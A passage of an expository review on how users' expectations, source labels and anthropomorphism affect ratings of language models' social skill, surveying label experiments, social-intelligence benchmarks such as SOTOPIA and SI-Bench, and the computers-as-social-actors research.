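# How users' social expectations shape judgments of a language model's social skill

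## What is being judged when a machine is called socially skilled

A language model is a computer program that answers text with text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. People turn to chatbots for company, comfort and advice about other people, and researchers often measure how well chatbots provide these by asking users. Users' answers depend on what the chatbot wrote, what they expected of it, and who or what they thought was writing.

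In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 500 readers rate short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship may be ending. Some readers were told beforehand that a person wrote the advice, and others that an AI did. Both groups received texts drawn at random from the same pool of 100. Readers who saw the human label rated the advice's overall quality 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.60 among those who saw the AI label. For whether the author seemed to have feelings or experiences similar to the friend's, the averages were 3.41 and 3.08.

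The gap is modest, and an earlier run with 641 readers showed no significant effect of the label. The label may have been too easy to miss in that run. The researchers dropped 288 of the original 931 participants for misremembering their instructions, and in the second run they repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot.

Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and either kind could appear under either label. This separates the *actual source*, who or what wrote the text, from the *stated source*, who or what the reader is told wrote it. A *label effect* is the change in a rating when the stated source changes but the words stay the same. In the second run, the actual source affected ratings of overall quality more than the label did. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 and the human advice 3.46.

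Readers form a belief about who wrote a text even when nobody labels it. The licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed at about chance level whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed came from an expert. Their belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have attributed the advice to an expert because they liked it. Only assigning the labels at random can rule out the second explanation.

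### Social intelligence

The classic definition of social intelligence comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's magazine article *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), which separated skill with people from skill with machines and skill with ideas. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", or acting wisely in human relations. He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it.

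Thorndike thought social intelligence was hard to test. One could show a child photographs of faces and ask which woman is worried, but he doubted that pictures could substitute for real people. He thought most of the skill shows only when someone has real people to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture. A typed conversation gives a chatbot a real person to respond to and time to adapt, but no use of face, voice or gesture.

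In *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the study of social intelligence from Thorndike to J. P. Guilford. In 1967, Guilford divided the ability into separate operations, such as reading behaviour, remembering social cues and evaluating situations between people, so that researchers could measure each one. In the 1980s, psychologists turned to *theory of mind*, which the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* describes as the capacity to understand that other people have beliefs, desires and intentions different from one's own.

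Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, list the components that current frameworks commonly include:

- social perception, such as noticing that someone is irritated;
- social knowledge and memory, such as knowing what one says at a funeral, or what this person said last week;
- social reasoning, including theory of mind, such as working out that the irritation comes from a misunderstanding;
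- social interaction, which is the conduct itself: what one says, and when.

Lists of the abilities that make up social intelligence vary. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues add handling emotion and having a sense of one's role, since a tutor and a companion should not sound alike. The lists share an idea close to Thorndike's original definition of social intelligence as the ability to understand other people and deal with them effectively.

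### Skill shown and skill credited

Thorndike also noted that when we rate other people's intelligence, we unconsciously take a sort of average of their abilities. A user who calls a chatbot socially intelligent is probably doing much the same, combining things like a good memory and a clumsy apology into one judgment. That judgment is *attributed skill*, the social ability that a user or observer credits to a model. *Demonstrated skill* is what the model reliably does in social tasks, measured without asking people for their impression of it. Mathur and colleagues found that 63.5% of 200 US adults agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, but they point out that attributed and demonstrated skill can each occur without the other.

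A model may have social skill that a user might never credit. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) tests models on 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each of which broke off at an awkward moment, such as an ironic remark or a test of sincerity. Each model first analysed the other person's motives and feelings and then wrote a reply, and three annotators scored both from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, scored 8.04 for its reading of the other person's motivation, while a human expert scored 5.68. However, its best replies averaged 5.94, and the expert's averaged 6.40. A conversation partner would have ranked the model below the expert, because they see only the reply.

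The comparison has weaknesses. The expert was a single graduate student, and the scoring rewarded detailed analysis, which the models produced at greater length. The annotators were also relying on impressions to some extent, though they used a rubric. Still, they scored the analysis separately from the reply, so they could assess something that users don't see.

An experiment on making friends shows the opposite case, credit without the skill. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students trade answers to a series of questions with a partner online. People in a laboratory, or an older Google model playing fictional students, had written the partner's answers beforehand, so nothing a student typed could change them. The program added pauses of a few seconds to make the partner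 seem present. The students' sense of closeness to the partner rose by about one step on a nine-step scale, and it also rose among those who believed they were talking to an AI. Closeness is a feeling about a partner and only indirectly a judgment of the partner's skill, but here it grew even though the partner could not adapt to the student.

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored replies by three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and human replies 3.71, although the models' replies tended to follow a template. A reply that follows a good template may still be what a distressed person wants to read, but the high scores do not show that the models tailored their replies to the person.

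### What people bring to the conversation

An *expectation* is what a person believes, before or during a conversation, about what the partner can and will do. Some expectations come from earlier use or the news, and others from the researchers. *Framing* is a description of the model that people get before they use it. Mathur and colleagues deliberately told their respondents to assume that the agents in a set of imagined situations would perform at least as well as an average human, to keep doubts about competence out of the answers. Another researcher could give the same instruction in passing and never notice its effect.

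*Anthropomorphism* means crediting a non-human thing with human traits, feelings, intentions or understanding. People can do this without being mistaken about what the thing is. A 20-year-old man quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said that ChatGPT had answered him "more like a human who genuinely cared about the loss of my father". He also said it felt as though no real human was behind the messages. He credited ChatGPT with care while knowing what it was, and opened up more as a result.

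### Whether a score measures what its name says

Psychologists use the word *construct* for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or empathy. A score has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is named after. A bathroom scale that also responded to its owner's mood would give precise numbers but measure weight poorly. Tests of social intelligence have had this problem from early on. Thorndike's son, Robert L. Thorndike, reported that critics faulted one of the better-known tests for correlating only weakly with other tests.

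With chatbots, the wording of the questions often makes it unclear what is being judged. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine situations such as finding that their father had died before they could tell him how much they cared. The participants then read a reply and rated their agreement with six statements about it. "The response was empathetic" is about the text, "I feel connected to the responder" is about whoever wrote it, and "Reading this response makes me feel comforted" is about the reader. In the first of the four studies, all six statements counted toward the quality of the response. For the second, the researchers moved the statement about connection to a separate group of exploratory questions because they suspected that people's ideas about fake empathy might affect their answers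 to it.

The suspicion fits the break-up advice. A reader who sees "AI" and then marks down the author for not seeming to share a friend's feelings may be reasoning that machines don't go through break-ups, rather than showing prejudice against the text. In that case, the lower mark is a sensible answer to the question but a poor measure of how well the advice was written. The advice's actual source made no significant difference to ratings on this item in either run of the experiment.

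Other label experiments found that labels change some ratings and not others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the human label raised ratings of empathy and reliability by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation and left comprehensibility unchanged. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought less of the source's competence but no less of the advice. Labels can affect judgments of the advice as well as its author, though. In the second break-up run, the rating of the advice as a whole also fell.

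### From belief to rating

A user begins with an expectation about their conversation partner and behaves accordingly. The model replies to that behaviour, and the user takes in the replies, compares them with some standard, and gives a rating. The initial expectation can also affect nearly every later step in this process.

Users' expectations can change how they act in a conversation. Kleinert and colleagues gave some students a partner labelled human and others a partner labelled AI, with the same prepared answers behind both labels. Students who thought they were writing to an AI wrote less (about 182 words against 198) and afterwards reported less closeness (3.72 against 4.17). Students who wrote more also tended to feel closer. This correlation fits the idea that students with the AI label felt less close partly because they put in less effort, but it may also be that students who already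 felt close wrote more.

A user's expectations can affect the model's replies by changing how the user behaves. This could not happen in that experiment because the answers were prepared in advance. It can happen in a live conversation, where a sceptical user who types four words gives the model less to work with than a trusting user who describes the whole quarrel. The sceptic may then get a worse reply and rate it accurately. In that case, the low expectation would have helped cause the poor reply, and the lower rating would reflect a real drop in the model's performance.

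Expectations can also affect how users read the replies. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose a human or an AI partner, then chatted with one or the other, which did not always match their choice. Among those who got an AI, participants who had chosen one rated its empathy higher than those who had chosen a human. The researchers also had a language model score the AI's side of the conversations, and it found no significant difference in empathy between the two groups. The difference in ratings therefore seems to come from how participants read the replies, although people who choose an AI may differ in other ways too, and an empathy score could miss other changes in the replies. Users' comments in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* also suggest that reading matters. One participant found "the whole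 mimicking empathy" annoying, while another called the chatbot's message kind, knowing full well that it was automated.

Users also judge a reply by comparing it with something else, such as a friend's reply, last year's chatbot, or what they could have written themselves. Festor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly if they had first written advice of their own. High expectations may therefore lead a user to read an ordinary sentence generously, or to hold it to a higher standard.

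The last link is the rating itself, where the wording of the question determines whether a belief about machines counts as part of the answer. In both runs of the break-up experiment, people who thought well of AI gave higher ratings on all four questions. Their expectations may have raised their ratings, or some people may give high ratings on every scale.

Some studies involve only part of the chain. People who read finished advice cannot change what it says, so the label effect that Festor and colleagues found must have come from the reading, the standard or the question. The students in the friendship experiment could also put in less effort, but their partner's answers were fixed. In a live chat, expectations can affect the rating through every route at once, and a single rating at the end cannot separate them.

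## How conversations are used to test a model's social skill

Tests of a model's social skill differ in how much the model converses. In some, it answers exam questions about other people's conversations. In others, it talks with a person who then rates it. Most tests fit one of four set-ups.

| Set-up | What goes in | Who talks | Who scores | What the score can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test questions | A story or dialogue, with answer options | Nobody; the model picks an option | An answer key | Whether the model recognises a state of mind or a good move |
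| Replies added to a human dialogue | A conversation that stops at a difficult point | The model, for one turn | Trained readers | Whether readers think the model's next line is a good one |
| Role-play between models | A scene, two characters and their goals | Two models | Readers or another model | How well a model pursues a goal with that particular partner |
| Live conversation | A topic, a task or the person's own problem | A person and a model | The person, and sometimes readers too | How the exchange went for that person |

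Further down the table, the conversations come closer to ordinary use, and it becomes harder to say what produced a score.

### Written test questions

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took their questions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The researchers sampled 200 threads in which one reply earned a delta and another did not. A model reads the post and both replies and must pick the one that earned the delta. It also answers 1,200 multiple-choice questions about what the poster will believe, feel and intend after reading a reply.

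Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-397B picked the successful reply 76% of the time, and the best of three human participants did so 75% of the time. On the other questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best among the models, scoring 83% for beliefs, 59% for emotions and 80.5% for intentions, while the best human scores were 85%, 65% and 85%. The participants judged only 20 of the threads, so 75% means 15 right answers, and one more would have put the person ahead of the model. Length was also a clue, since the successful replies averaged 242 words and the others 155. When the researchers removed the threads whose replies differed most in length, every model's accuracy fell modestly.

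This set-up keeps people's impressions of the model out of the score, because the poster awarded the delta before any model saw the thread. The answer key for beliefs, emotions and intentions is less reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it from the poster's later response and three computer science students checked a tenth of it. More importantly, a model that can tell which of two replies will persuade someone may still be unable to write a persuasive reply.

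For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching scripts, such as one about a boy trying to escape bullying. The model plays the main character and, at each fork, chooses between ready-made lines, usually two. Its choice decides which scene comes next. An average script has nine or ten plot lines, and only one or two lead to the character's goal. A separate set of 2,493 questions tests whether the model can match a line to the ability it expresses, such as persuasion.

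On the separate questions, the best of 19 models trailed the average of 20 graduate students by 3.2 percentage points in Chinese and 4.6 in English. On reaching the goal, the best model trailed by 23.8 points in Chinese and 17.2 in English. Recognizing a persuasive line is apparently easier than choosing a series of lines that achieves the goal, and one bad choice can make the only successful ending unreachable.

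Some of the gap may reflect the models' preferences rather than their ability. The models tended to choose kind and cooperative lines even when these led to failure, and in 20 of the scripts, reaching the goal leaves someone else worse off. A model may be able to identify a ruthless line that would work and still not choose it. That choice is scored as a failure to reach the goal, just as misreading the scene would be.

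### Replies added to a dialogue

In SI-Bench, Huang and colleagues used 312 conversations from a Chinese app, taken from a collection of 2,221. Each conversation ends with one of twelve kinds of difficult remark, including euphemisms, rejections and tests of commitment. The model then writes the next line on behalf of one of the two users. People wrote everything before that line, so the conversations contain dialect, slang and the two users' real history with each other.

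Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than the human expert at understanding the other person but worse at replying, and its lead disappeared as the task moved from understanding toward action. On a ten-point scale, it was 2.60 points ahead of the expert in explaining what had caused the remark and 0.54 ahead in choosing what to aim for, but 0.12 behind in choosing a strategy. Writing an analysis before replying did not reliably help. Annotators more often preferred the replies written without one, for all eight models and for the expert, although average scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

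The scoring guide reflects a particular view of social skill. A reply that is adequate but defensive gets 5, and only one that takes control of the conversation gets 10. That makes some sense for two people assessing each other on an app, but someone in mourning might well prefer the reply that scored 5.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the one-reply format on a larger scale, but a Qwen model wrote the dialogues. In one dialogue, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff and he has been answering emails at two in the morning. The model being tested writes Alex's thoughts and next line. Annotators compared versions by two unnamed models and voted for one, both or neither. The researchers used 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenarios to rank 15 models with the Elo system from chess, in which a win over a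 strong opponent counts for more.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest scores, which were similar. The annotators also had to explain their votes, and six of the ten most common themes in their comments were about what the character did. Most of these comments were complaints. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their acting rather than their understanding, which fits the result from the Chinese app. However, counts of complaints are weaker evidence than scores, because a clumsy line is easier to notice than a mistaken belief about what somebody knows.

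The ranking also depended on the kind of scene. Models that did well in conflicts did not necessarily do well in romantic scenes or among friends, so a single score for social skill may be a poor guide to how well a model will do in any particular use.

In both of these tests, nobody responds to the model's reply. Wang and colleagues limited the models to one reply because longer exchanges cost more to annotate, and they had already spent $132,400 on annotators. The annotators often commented on whether a reply would maintain or repair the relationship, though they could only guess.

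### Role-play between models

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lets the conversation continue by giving the model another model to talk to. The four benchmarks described so far all came later, and their designers discuss it as earlier work. The models in it are now old, but the design is still a good example of how such a test works.

Both sides first see a scenario, such as one in which a person is selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio and another person is interested. Each side then gets one of 40 characters to play, which GPT-4 generated with names, ages, jobs, personalities, values and secrets. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing.

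Each character also has a private goal. The buyer wants to pay $80 for the chair and the seller wants to get $90, and neither knows the other's figure. They take turns, and on each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, all in text. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. A rater who can see both goals then gives each character seven scores.

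| Score | Range | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its relationship or reputation got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
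| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something private |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke a norm or a law |

The last two scores cannot be positive because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as the least one can expect.

No price for the chair satisfies both sides. At $85, each misses their target by $5. Suppose one seller insults the buyer, refuses to lower his price and gets $90. A rater might give him 10 for his goal and −3 for the relationship. Another seller tells the buyer about the chair's history and accepts $80. He might get 2 for his goal and 1 for the relationship. The instructions leave little room for a higher relationship score, because they reserve a 5 for something like strangers becoming best friends and recommend 0 or 1 when two people have simply reached an agreement.

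Which seller has more social skill depends on whether the seller will ever need the buyer's goodwill, which the scenario leaves open. Zhou and colleagues also report an overall score, the average of all seven scores. If the other five scores are equal, the rude seller's two add up to 7 and the friendly seller's to 3, so the rude seller's average is 4/7, or about 0.57 points, higher. Someone who sees only the average would not know that the rude seller lost the buyer's goodwill to get his result.

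The researchers ran 450 combinations of scenario and characters with every pairing of four models. GPT-4 scored highest on achieving its goals, averaging 7.62, ahead of GPT-3.5 (6.45), Meta's Llama 2 (5.38) and a smaller model called MPT (4.10). GPT-4 gave these scores itself, but human raters put the three models they scored in the same order, and GPT-4's scores for models' goal completion correlated fairly well with theirs.

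Strong models scored lower when paired with weak partners. In one scene, two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer GPT-4's question, GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task. GPT-4's low score in that scene partly reflects Llama 2's behaviour. A human partner can also affect a model's score by being chatty, curt, or suspicious of machines.

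### People against GPT-4

To compare models with people, Zhou and colleagues chose 20 tasks that were especially hard for GPT-4. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 on these tasks and 20 between two people. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for goal completion, people talking to GPT-4 averaged 5.95, and people talking to each other averaged 6.15.

GPT-4 also gave those scores. Human raters gave GPT-4 5.25 and its human partners 6.53, again a significant difference. They gave people talking to each other 6.05, which was not significantly higher than GPT-4's score. On the other six scores, neither GPT-4 nor the human raters found a significant difference between GPT-4 and people.

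The transcripts suggest why GPT-4 fell short. When it played a buyer with a target price of $454 for a phone, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that amount, so bargaining could only push the price above its target. A person with the same goal opened at $400. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people held out for what they wanted.

The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-4, and the human raters did not know who had played which character, so a label effect cannot explain the gap. The participants may still have guessed, since GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and kept restating what its partner had just said. Someone who suspected a machine might have bargained harder or felt less embarrassed about refusing.

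The choice of tasks also favoured the people. The researchers selected scenes that were hard for GPT-4 but did not also select scenes for being hard for people, so the size of the gap cannot be generalised to ordinary situations. The experiment does show that a fluent and believable model from 2023 could be a poor negotiator. GPT-4 scored 9.25 for believability in the same conversations.

### Taking part and looking on

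The people in that experiment played characters, and somebody else scored them. In most live tests, the person who talked to the model also rates it. This is a *first-person rating*, while a *third-party rating* comes from someone who only reads or watches the exchange. The two ratings can differ even for the same conversation.

In an early study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) used a framework called HALIE and collected 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four models. In one task, 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword with a model's help. Users found TextDavinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, clearly the most helpful on all five puzzles. But its users got significantly more letters right on only one of the five, and they did worse on another. A smaller model, TextBabbage, ranked second for helpfulness, though its users got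 the fewest letters right, 47%.

Lee and colleagues suspect that these models gave wrong answers so fluently and confidently that users felt helped. Although a crossword is hardly a social task, its known solution makes it possible to check whether users who felt helped actually were. There is no such check in a conversation about a quarrel with a sister. The researchers also found that users and outside annotators judged the models differently in a text summarisation task.

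The person in a conversation knows things that an onlooker doesn't. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 conversations between 11 participants and unidentified models, on topics ranging from hobbies to money. The participants then answered yes-or-no questions about each turn, covering what the model had done and what they had wanted it to do. They also compared three replies for each turn: the original, a second attempt by the model made with their preferences as input, and one they wrote themselves.

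Eleven models then read the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. All of them predicted what the participant thought the model had done (83 to 86% correct) better than what the participant had wanted (77 to 83%). Predicting which of two replies the participant preferred was much harder. The best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the rankings of five models were slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own. People might have done better than these models, but they would have lacked the same information, because a transcript shows that the model offered advice but often doesn't show that the person only wanted to complain.

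Taking part may also change how people judge the same behaviour. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), some participants spoke to an AI through software that altered their accent or apparent gender, while others judged such exchanges as observers. The AI's replies were the same for both groups. Those who spoke to the AI found harmless replies more acceptable than the observers did (3.73 against 3.27) and trusted the AI more (3.51 against 3.06). The groups did not differ significantly on replies that might be biased or otherwise worrying. The altered voice may itself have affected people's judgments, so the study does not isolate the effect of taking part.

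First-person ratings can be too generous to distinguish one conversation from another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares participants' ratings of 65 emotional-support chats with a model judge's scores for the same chats. Most ratings of the supporter were 4 or 5 out of 5. The strongest correlation with the judge's scores was 0.40, for the supporters' ratings of their own replies rather than the ratings from people seeking help. Correlations between two human raters of conversation quality are usually 0.3 to 0.5, so this figure does not show that the judge or the participants were wrong. The high ratings also left little variation for any judge to predict.

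Whether a researcher should use ratings from users or onlookers depends on the question. The user is best placed to judge whether a reply was comforting. Users are much less able to judge whether the advice was sound, or whether another model would have done better, since they usually see only one model's replies. An onlooker can compare several replies side by side but has to guess what the user needed.

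### What only a live conversation can test

People in conversation constantly check whether they have understood each other and correct any misunderstandings, a process linguists call *repair*. Tests that use a written question or ask for a single added reply don't allow for repair. Two models can attempt it in conversation, as GPT-4 did with Llama 2, but they are repairing another model's confusion. Real people misunderstand in ways that no scriptwriter planned, and they may also take offence, change the subject, or realise halfway through that they asked the wrong question.

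Users make up for some of a model's mistakes. One person who did the crossword with TextDavinci learned to ask the same question several ways before trusting the answer. In another of the tasks that Lee and colleagues set, people answered quiz questions with a model's help. TextBabbage was the least accurate model on nutrition when it answered alone, yet people who used it for the nutrition questions did as well as those with the best assistant. A test without users would have ranked it last, but some of the credit for the result with users belongs to the people who worked out how to question it.

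Live conversation also tests whether a model adapts to the person using it. Lee and colleagues had 189 people chat with the models about everyday social situations and mark any reply that could have fitted many other conversations. TextDavinci made sense more often than the plainer model Davinci, and users more often felt that it connected with them or understood the situation. But 92% of Davinci's replies were specific to what the user had said, compared with 83% of TextDavinci's, and users were equally willing to keep talking to either model. When somebody mentioned a cat, TextDavinci's five sample replies all asked for the cat's name. A reader who saw only one of those replies would have no reason to mark it down, because the question suits anyone with a cat.

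In a live test, the person's expectations affect the ratings they give. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants chose an AI or a human partner, but the researchers then assigned partners at random. People who got their choice reported more empathy, satisfaction and enjoyment, and more desire to continue. The AI listener scored higher than the human listener only among participants who had chosen an AI. Researchers would therefore conclude that the AI was the better listener if they recruited only people who preferred an AI, but not if they recruited only people who preferred a human.

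## Why people credit a language model with social qualities

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It found patterns in what the user typed and used fixed rules to turn them into a reply. People responded to it much as they would to a person, and this tendency became known as the *ELIZA effect*. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which measures the energy chatbots use to answer a "thank you", applies the term to the politeness of today's users.

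People may thank a chatbot out of habit, or because they feel that something at the other end appreciates it. One of the two main explanations for such behaviour is that people respond socially to machines automatically, whatever they believe about them. The other is that people fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about people, and do this more when they lack company or want to predict what the machine will do.

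### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues tested whether rules about how people treat each other still hold when one party is a computer. Their research programme is called *computers are social actors*. Reeves and Nass (1996) summed it up in the equation "media equal real life". They argued that the human brain evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so people react to social signals before thinking about where they come from. If so, age and experience with computers should make little difference to how people react.

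People tend to give a kinder answer when you ask what they think of you than when somebody else asks. This is one of the social rules researchers tested, using 30 Stanford students. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure step by step.

A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, including that 43% of teenagers kiss on the first date. The students believed it was choosing facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone got the same 20. The computer then gave them a 12-question test, told every student that 8 answers were right, and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and never mentioned feelings. The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent". Ten students gave their ratings on the computer that had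 taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 among those who answered on a different computer. The first group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Both groups had received the same lesson, so the difference seems to come from which computer collected the answers. Users who rate a chatbot within the chat at the end of a conversation are in the same position as the first group.

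Other experiments in the programme used equally slight cues. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues gave computers a dominant or submissive personality. After testing 48 participants, they concluded that people respond to such personalities as they would to similar human ones.

In a later review, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that anthropomorphism could not explain their findings. They defined the term as a sincere belief that the computer has human characteristics, and their participants denied that computers deserved social treatment. The disagreement is partly about definition, because in a broader sense of the word, people can anthropomorphise a machine without that belief. A student who is polite to a computer may be doing something close to that.

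### The failed replication

In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 young adults at a Dutch university, using the original scripts but leaving out the group that answered on paper. This time the two remaining groups both gave the computer an average score of 5.7, and their answers varied about equally. With this sample, the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

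Heyselaar attributes people's social responses to computers to novelty. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly used computers for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. People may respond socially to a technology only while it is unfamiliar, in which case the social response to chatbots should fade as well. Such fading would be a serious problem for the evolutionary explanation, because people's habits have changed a great deal in 30 years without their brains evolving.

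The result has other possible explanations. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume all computers are connected, so participants in the second room may have thought the first computer would see their answers, and been polite too. Both groups' scores were close to the original polite group's 5.6, which fits this idea, but students in different countries and decades may use a rating scale differently. The original groups also had only ten people each, and groups that small are more likely to show large differences by chance.

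The replication is weaker evidence about chatbots than about desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still predicts that people will treat language models socially, because the models are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. This is reasonable, but if people do so because the models are new, studies from the first years of chatbots may overstate how socially people will treat them later.

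Politeness is one of many social responses people have to machines. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared a human partner with a machine partner that performed the task equally well. The machines included robots, rule-based programs and recent generative AI, and in some studies a person secretly operated them. The table gives some of the average differences in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means that the machine received less of the response than the human did.

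| What the studies measured | Machine compared with human | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (the capacity to act intentionally) | −0.71 | Yes |
| Competence | −0.46 | Yes |
| Likeability | −0.35 | Yes |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.11 | No |
| Trust, as people showed it in their behaviour | −0.02 | No |
| How much people revealed about themselves | +0.03 | No |

People treat machines like other people in some respects but not all. They trusted machines about as much as they trusted other people and told them about as much, but they thought less of them and were less generous toward them. The lower competence ratings matter most here because the machines and people had performed equally well, so part of the difference must have come from something other than performance.

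How people met their partner also mattered. The gap in competence was 0.71 in studies where they met face to face and 0.28 where they met through a computer, and it was not significant where both partners looked alike. On qualities such as rapport and empathy, machines did much worse when people only imagined the encounter (−0.71) but not when they had one (0.08). These comparisons are between studies that may also have differed in other ways. Still, surveys in which people imagine a chatbot may show a prejudice that would not appear in a conversation.

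### Knowledge, prediction and company

The second explanation is the *three-factor theory*, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), people anthropomorphise more under three conditions.

The first reason people credit a language model with social qualities is that knowledge about people comes easily to mind and seems to apply. Users know a great deal about people, but few know how a language model works. When a chatbot writes "I see what you mean", the closest comparison most users have is a person who understands them.

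The second reason is that people want to understand and predict the model. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Artificial Personality Model* that giving something human qualities reduces uncertainty about what it will do. A user who decides that a chatbot "got offended" has something to try next, such as an apology. The user may be wrong, and the apology may appear to work for some other reason.

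The third is a lack of human company, so the theory predicts that lonely people anthropomorphise more. Fabes and colleagues report that loneliness correlates with anthropomorphism of chatbots, and with emotional connection and trust. This doesn't show that loneliness is the cause, because people who find chatbots humanlike might come to spend less time with others.

Unlike the social-actors account, the three-factor theory predicts that people will differ from one another and change over time. It can also explain Heyselaar's result, since people who grew up with desktop computers know a lot about them and no longer need to rely on what they know about people. But a theory with three factors can explain almost any result after the fact. If lonely people did not anthropomorphise a particular chatbot, for example, one could say that the chatbot was easy for them to predict. To test the theory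 properly, researchers would need to predict the result beforehand and change one factor at a time.

Neither explanation requires chatbots to be especially humanlike. Dregger and colleagues mention a company survey in which more than half of 8,000 owners of robotic vacuum cleaners had named theirs. Language is a much stronger social cue than a vacuum cleaner's movement, so people probably credit chatbots with social qualities as well.

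### What people count as social intelligence

In April 2026, Mathur and colleagues asked 200 US adults whether they had ever interacted with an AI agent they saw as socially intelligent. Most (89%) said yes, and nearly all of those who did meant a chatbot. Fewer people, the 63.5% mentioned earlier, agreed with the general statement that current AI agents have social intelligence. The two figures are compatible, because someone can see one chatbot as socially intelligent without thinking that AI agents in general are.

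The participants also rated seven more specific abilities. Mathur and colleagues measured how closely each of these ratings tracked the general one using a rank correlation, rho, which is 0 when two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 when they put people in the same order.

| Statement about current AI agents | Correlation with "have social intelligence" |
|---|---|
| They recognise and respond appropriately to emotion | .636 |
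| They feel natural and human-like | .560 |
| They are pleasant and sociable | .555 |
| They understand what is ethically right and wrong | .549 |
| They build rapport and trust | .530 |
| They act with purpose and follow their own intentions | .367 |

Purpose had the weakest link of all seven, with an average rating of 2.94 out of 5, just below the midpoint. Many people evidently think an agent can be socially intelligent without wanting anything. Participants' own descriptions were also mostly about behaviour, most commonly managing a conversation well (36% of participants), communicating like a human (31.5%) and grasping the current situation (30%). Only two of the 200 objected that no AI could be socially intelligent, because that requires real feeling or understanding.

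Before the first question, all participants read definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and saw pictures of chatbots and robots. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped what people understood by social intelligence. People who had never thought of a chatbot in those terms might otherwise have answered differently. Some of the correlations may also reflect a general liking for AI, which would raise every rating, but that alone would not explain why emotion mattered so much more than purpose.

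The survey asked people about agents they remembered, so it can't show what a chatbot has to do for people to credit it with social qualities. Researchers have to change the chatbot to find that out.

### Wording that makes a chatbot seem human

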